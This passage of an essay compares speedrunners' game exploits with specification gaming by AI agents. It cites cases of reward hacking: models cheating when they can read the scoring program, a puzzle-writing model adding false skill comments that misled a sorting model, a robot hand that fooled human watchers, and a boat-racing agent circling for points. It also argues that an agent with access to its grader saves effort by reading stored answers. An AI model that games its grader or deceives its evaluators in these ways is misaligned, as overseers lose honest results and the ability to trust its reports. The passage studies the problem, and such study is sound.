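Speedrunners also wanted exploits and understood them. They read machine code, shared what they learned, and knew they were breaking the game. A program trained to raise a score does not set out to find exploits. The agents in *Q\*bert* and *NetHack* found them anyway, and *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* argues that ignorance can even help, because a searcher with no preconceptions about what a game is supposed to be cannot be misled by them. But neither agent wrote a program inside its game. In every game where players did so, somebody had to work out what the processor would do with particular bytes.

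The objection is therefore good against systems that search blindly but much weaker against current models, which can read code. The results for o3 suggest that these models cheat far more often when they can read the scoring program.

A more technical objection is that training reinforces only behaviour that occurs. If an exploit brings no reward until its last step, the agent has to stumble on the whole sequence by chance. At one point, Masterjun needed eleven exact bytes to write the ending of *Super Mario World* in the drawing list. Random bytes would match them about once in 3 × 10^26 tries, which is more than any training run makes.

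This rules out many deep exploits for a program that starts from nothing and acts at random, but there are ways around it. The early steps may be useful on their own, as the edible Chucks were when they let runners skip most of a castle, three years before they led to code execution. Language models also start with a great deal of human knowledge, including how people have exploited other software. And an agent can search during a single task, without further training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes this kind of search from training and studies what models do in use, in eight settings, only three of which involve programming. An agent that reads an error message, forms a theory and tries again works much like a glitch hunter, and it may need the exploit to succeed only once.

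Developers can fix a flawed scoring rule, unlike a game on a 1985 cartridge, and the fix often works. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests from the models brought cheating close to zero. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another sorted them by the skills they required. The first model began adding comments that listed skills its puzzles did not use, and the second sorted the puzzles according to those comments. The researchers fixed this by removing the comments before sorting.

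However, a repair fixes only the flaw that somebody has noticed. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek that Dharna and colleagues also describe, the hiders at first picked up a wall and ran away with it forever, because the playing area had no edge. The researchers added boundaries, but the hiders later pushed ramps through them, out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, which the simulated physics should not have allowed.

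The flaw can also be harder to notice than to fix. Speedrunners publish their methods, so communities know what to ban, but an AI system gets a high score whether or not anyone checks how it did so. Replacing the scoring program with a human judge does not solve this problem. A robot hand meant to grasp objects learned to hover between the object and the camera, and the people watching thought it had succeeded. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that rewards learned from human feedback avoid the most obvious mistakes, but that systems can still exploit them.

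The deepest exploit may also not improve the score. Code execution in *Super Mario Bros.* loses time, so a program trained only to finish quickly would have no reason to use it, even if it found the exploit. OpenAI's *Minecraft* agents show the same effect. They could click on a recipe and close the menu early, which made an item appear in the inventory without being real. The scoring rule counted the item, and one version of the agent kept collecting that reward and never learned to make a pickaxe. Another version, which had first learned from recordings of people's opening minutes of play, made real tools, reached the larger rewards that depend on them, and had little to gain from the trick.

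This objection exposes a gap in the argument, because the depth of an exploit doesn't determine how much harm it does. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and went round in circles, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored 20 per cent more than human players on average and never finished the race. This is only step 1 on the depth scale, play within the rules, yet the agent failed completely at what its developers wanted.

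An exploit matters if it takes less effort than earning the same score honestly. In *Super Mario Bros.* the exploit takes more effort, but for an AI agent that can reach its own grader, it may take less. Reading a stored answer takes a few steps however hard the question is, so the agent saves more effort by cheating on harder tasks.
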